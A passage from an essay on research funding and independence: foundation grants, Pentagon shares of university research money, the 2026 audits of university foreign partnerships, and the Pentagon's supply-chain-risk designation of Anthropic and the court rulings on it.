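But Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, was an insider who had been national security adviser during the escalation in Vietnam and, before that, a dean at Harvard. He made the university grants a personal priority and bypassed the foundation's usual procedures. Foundations have also influenced the questions researchers ask. When two scholars who had been studying how to abolish nuclear weapons applied to MacArthur in 2015, its staff told them to change the subject to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers", a request that a defence agency could also have made.

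Foundations can also be secretive. A political scientist wrote a book on Russia's wars in Chechnya with money from the Smith Richardson Foundation, and he recalls that a programme officer asked him not to acknowledge the funding. DARPA wants credit for the research it funds, so readers of Hall's paper would probably know more about her sponsor than readers of the book knew about his.

Foundation money's biggest weakness has been that it doesn't last. After the Cold War, Ford turned to social problems in the United States, and MacArthur ended its general support for Cornell's programme. In 1978, Ford had tried to prevent a collapse by giving Cornell a $500,000 endowment, on condition that the university add $250,000 and pay the programme a further $30,000 a year, rising over time. Cornell never made the annual payments, and nobody enforced the condition.

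Government money has proved no safer. The Pentagon launched the Minerva Research Initiative in 2008 to fund social science at universities, and by 2024 the programme was spending $46.8 million a year. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Through Minerva, the political scientist Jason Lyall received declassified data on American airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq, which no foundation could have offered him. He found that insurgent attacks increased around the places that aircraft had bombed, and he presented this unwelcome result to senior audiences. Some listeners were delighted, because the attacks were predictable enough to help the Air Force find targets. They offered him newer data if he would run his analysis in close to real time, but he refused.

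For AI safety researchers, foundation money is most useful for questions defence agencies and AI companies have reasons to avoid, such as whether an army should use a system at all. It works best as a long grant whose funder and selection criteria are public. Researchers should also ask how the foundation invests. If most of its endowment is in AI companies, its future grants depend on their share prices. Reyes could then sell her $6,000 of shares and still have an indirect stake in the companies she tests, and none of the federal rules would require her to disclose that stake.

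## Pentagon pressure on universities and an AI company in 2026

Professor Hall needs DARPA's goodwill to win her next award, even though she has no shares to disclose. Her university needs that goodwill too. In 2026 the Pentagon openly used this kind of dependence to apply pressure. It told 30 universities to examine their foreign partnerships or risk losing research money. It also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for limits on how the government could use its AI models.

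### How much research the Pentagon pays for

US universities spent $64.6 billion of federal money on research in the 2024 fiscal year. The Defense Department supplied $10.2 billion (16%) and the health department supplied 55%, according to *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), which presents an annual survey by NCSES, NSF's statistics centre. The Pentagon's share is much larger in some fields than in others. The percentages below come from NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, which breaks down the spending by agency and field.

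| Field | Federal money ($ billion) | Defence share | NSF share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 64.6 | 16% | 11% |
| Computer and information sciences | 2.6 | 44% | 35% |
| Electrical and communications engineering | 3.2 | 60% | 18% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 0.7 | 28% | 37% |
| Physical sciences | 4.9 | 17% | 27% |
| Life sciences | 36.6 | 5% | 3% |

The Pentagon is the largest federal funder of university computer science and spends about six times as much on it as all companies combined, which contributed $188 million. Companies may have more influence than this figure suggests, because it probably leaves out free computing and access to models.

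The survey's figures overstate how much ordinary departments depend on defence money because they include UARCs, though not FFRDCs such as Lincoln Laboratory. One UARC, the Applied Physics Laboratory, spent $2.55 billion on research that year. NCSES does not report how much of the defence money for computer science went to UARCs. If half of it did, the Pentagon supplied about 28% of the federal money for the rest of the field, much less than NSF did.

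In the physical sciences and engineering, dependence has fallen far below its 1949 level of 96%. The Pentagon and the Energy Department, which inherited much of the Atomic Energy Commission's work, together supplied about 50% of the federal money in 2024, including a good deal for civilian energy research. But the Pentagon's part is growing. In 2015 it and NSF spent almost the same amount at universities. By 2024 the Pentagon's spending there had doubled, before adjusting for inflation, while NSF's had risen by 40%.

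### Fewer grants from civilian agencies

Those figures end in June 2024, before the second Trump administration began to cut and delay civilian research funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) made nearly 12% fewer grants in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before Trump took office, according to *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026). NIH still committed its whole budget in both 2025 and 2026, but *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (Association of American Medical Colleges, 2026) reports that it made awards so late that universities did not know which projects had money until near the end of the year. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its grants nine days before its fiscal year ended.

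The Pentagon has cut some research of its own, including the Minerva programme in social science, but defence money has held up well at two large universities. The University of Texas at Austin spent $393 million in defence research money in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly half of its federal research money and more than twice what it received from NSF, according to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). Penn State (2026) reported that its defence funding rose by $43.8 million in 2025–26. But funding for its Applied Research Laboratory, which works mainly for the Pentagon, rose by $48.2 million, so the rest of the campus probably saw little of the increase. Both universities run university-affiliated research centres (UARCs), so their figures are a poor guide to defence funding in an ordinary computer science department.

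The cuts may change the national shares only slowly. If NSF spent a tenth less on computer science and nothing else changed, the Pentagon's share would rise from 44% to 46%. But the cuts can affect an individual researcher much sooner. If NSF turns down or delays her proposal on deceptive models while DARPA has an open call on the same subject, she has a strong reason to apply to DARPA.

### From officers' courses to foreign partners

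The Pentagon first moved against leading universities in 2026 by restricting where it sent officers to study. In February Hegseth announced that it would stop sending service members to Harvard for graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate courses. He soon extended the policy to other universities. The universities lost students and contacts, but the policy did not in itself take away research grants.

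The Trump administration had already frozen $2.2 billion of Harvard's multi-year grants in 2025. The university's federal research revenue then fell by nearly 20% in the 2026 fiscal year, to $506 million, according to *Harvard's Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026*, a Harvard Crimson article reposted by Nidever (2026). The freeze involved the whole government, not just the Pentagon, but it gave other universities reason to take threats to their funding seriously.

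That threat came in August and was based on a list of foreign institutions that the Pentagon believes raise the risk of someone misusing US-funded research. The Pentagon keeps the list under Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, which directs it to protect university research from foreign exploitation. The Department of War (2026) published an updated list on 23 July and advised "strict caution" about working with, funding or sharing data with anyone on it. The list names 130 institutions, most of them Chinese, with some in Russia and Iran.

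The Pentagon is not allowed to fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution. On 17 August it ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign collaborations and end the problematic ones within two weeks. The list of universities in Harper (2026), *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*, includes MIT, Harvard, Berkeley, Johns Hopkins, Cornell and Duke, as well as much smaller institutions such as Drake and Bryant.

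The funding ban, as the Pentagon describes it, applies only to research that the Pentagon pays for, so it would not cover a chemist who uses an NIH grant to work with a listed Chinese university. The Department of War went further in its August order. It told the universities to audit "all identified foreign collaborations" and said they had to comply to remain eligible for "future federal research funding", which on its face includes money from civilian agencies. A university might therefore ask the chemist to end the collaboration to protect an engineer's defence contract, even if she had never applied for Pentagon funding.

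### The reasons for the audits and the objections

The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent intellectual property theft and unauthorised technology transfers. Anyone can read the published results of fundamental research, but a joint project can also give a partner unpublished data, practical skills and access to equipment. The concern is easy to understand when the partner is China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which is on the list. The Pentagon also had reason to think its existing checks were weak, because its inspector general had found that two overseers were too few to vet 27,000 research awards for foreign ties (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*).

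Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university leaders, objected that the Pentagon's announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told the Associated Press that the council had helped develop the first version of the list, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. In Hollingsworth (2026), *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*, she also worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships older than the list. That would be unfair to universities that had already ended those partnerships, but if a partnership was still running, its age would do little to reduce the risk.

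The Pentagon did not explain how it chose the 30 universities. Physics World pointed out that the administration had been criticising prominent universities over other matters, including antisemitism and diversity policies. The House Select Committee on China gave a more ordinary explanation, saying that many of the 30 had appeared in its investigations of research security. The list also includes Drake and Bryant, which makes it look less like a campaign against famous universities. But without published criteria, a university that wants to avoid the next round of audits can only guess what would put it on the list.

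### What the universities ended

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with listed institutions. It counted more than 80 "termination-related actions" and did not say any university would lose money. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the audits, promised the work would continue and warned that institutions with poor research security were "on notice".

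Some of the 80 actions ended relationships with institutions that were not on the list. The Pentagon called these "precautionary terminations". It also praised seven universities, including Texas and Penn State, for going beyond what an official called "minimum compliance" (*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities*, 2026). Dependence on defence money does not fully explain the choice of universities, since Johns Hopkins, which has a huge defence laboratory, was not among the seven. Still, universities ended these unlisted partnerships while the Pentagon was threatening their funding.

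The October announcement did not describe the individual relationships. They could have been joint laboratories, student exchanges or agreements unused for years, and the loss to science would differ greatly between them. Losing a partnership to test whether language models deceive their users would be serious, because a foreign team with its own models and a different sponsor can give a result some of the credibility that a defence-funded team lacks. Universities could show how much they had lost by publishing each partnership's subject, who had asked for it to end and why.

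Sternstein reports that the Pentagon plans to expand its screening by using software to check the foreign ties of the academics it funds, including AI experts. David Cattler, who used to run the agency that vets people for security clearances, told her that such tools are extremely useful for finding patterns, but that human analysts have to judge context and intent. If software wrongly flagged only 1% of 27,000 awards, someone would have to clear 270 of them, and a researcher could lose her place on a year-long project while she waited. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then, by Sternstein's account, dropped nearly all the charges. A professor who remembers those cases may decide to avoid Chinese co-authors, even though the Pentagon says co-authorship alone is no reason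 to refuse funding.

The audits restricted whom universities could work with and, by the Pentagon's account, were not a response to anything a researcher had published. The precautionary terminations are evidence that universities will do more than a rule requires to keep a sponsor happy, but they do not show that professors hide bad results about military AI. Cancelled partnerships usually leave a record, but a professor may quietly drop an error rate from her draft without leaving one, so investigators would need to compare drafts with published papers or survey researchers confidentially. A clear case of a sponsor ending a grant because of a paper would be stronger evidence than anything in the audits.

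### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials keep a supplier's products out of defence systems.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security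 risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument has some force, because a military that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier will not change the model's behaviour or withdraw it during an operation. But the Pentagon could have responded to an unacceptable contract term by buying from another supplier. The California ruling suggests that the government went further and punished the company for what it had said.

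### A supplier's terms and a scholar's findings

Anthropic wanted to control how a customer used its product, whereas the professor in the truck study can publish the classifier's error rate without telling the Army how to use the classifier. The designation therefore does not show that the Pentagon would punish her for reporting an unwelcome result.

The appeals court's reasoning would also be hard to apply to her paper, because she can't change the Army's classifier by publishing it. The reasoning would fit better if her university ran a monitoring tool that the Army depended on and the university could alter or switch off. Making the tool open source would reduce that worry, because the Army could keep its own copy, but the researchers would lose the kind of control Anthropic wanted to keep.

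The closest university parallel to Anthropic is a laboratory that insists on conditions on how its work is used. A team might, for example, agree to develop a method for controlling AI agents only if the Pentagon promised not to use it in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon might respond by funding another team. But after the Anthropic case, the university's lawyers would have to consider whether the Pentagon might also punish the university, and they might advise the team to drop the condition before the Pentagon saw it.

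A professor who asks only for freedom to publish is in a better legal position than Anthropic, which asked for a promise that the government was free to refuse. NSDD-189 supports her if her work is unclassified fundamental research. The California court's finding on retaliation might also help her if a sponsor punished her for a paper, since a paper is plainly speech. But it would not entitle her to a new grant, and an official could cite many ordinary reasons for not renewing her funding.

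She would also find it much harder to fight. Anthropic is a large company with other customers, and it could keep trading while its lawyers went from court to court. A university usually holds the grant on a professor's behalf, so its leaders would have to decide whether one project was worth a dispute with the sponsor of many others. At Texas, they would be weighing the project against $393 million a year. Even if the university sued and won, a doctoral student on a 12-month project might have left before the judgment.

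The designation could affect academic research more directly if the Pentagon applied it to the tools that funded researchers use. A team might then be unable to use defence money to study Claude, even to look for its faults. The Pentagon could prevent this by stating that its ban on a supplier does not cover research on the supplier's models.
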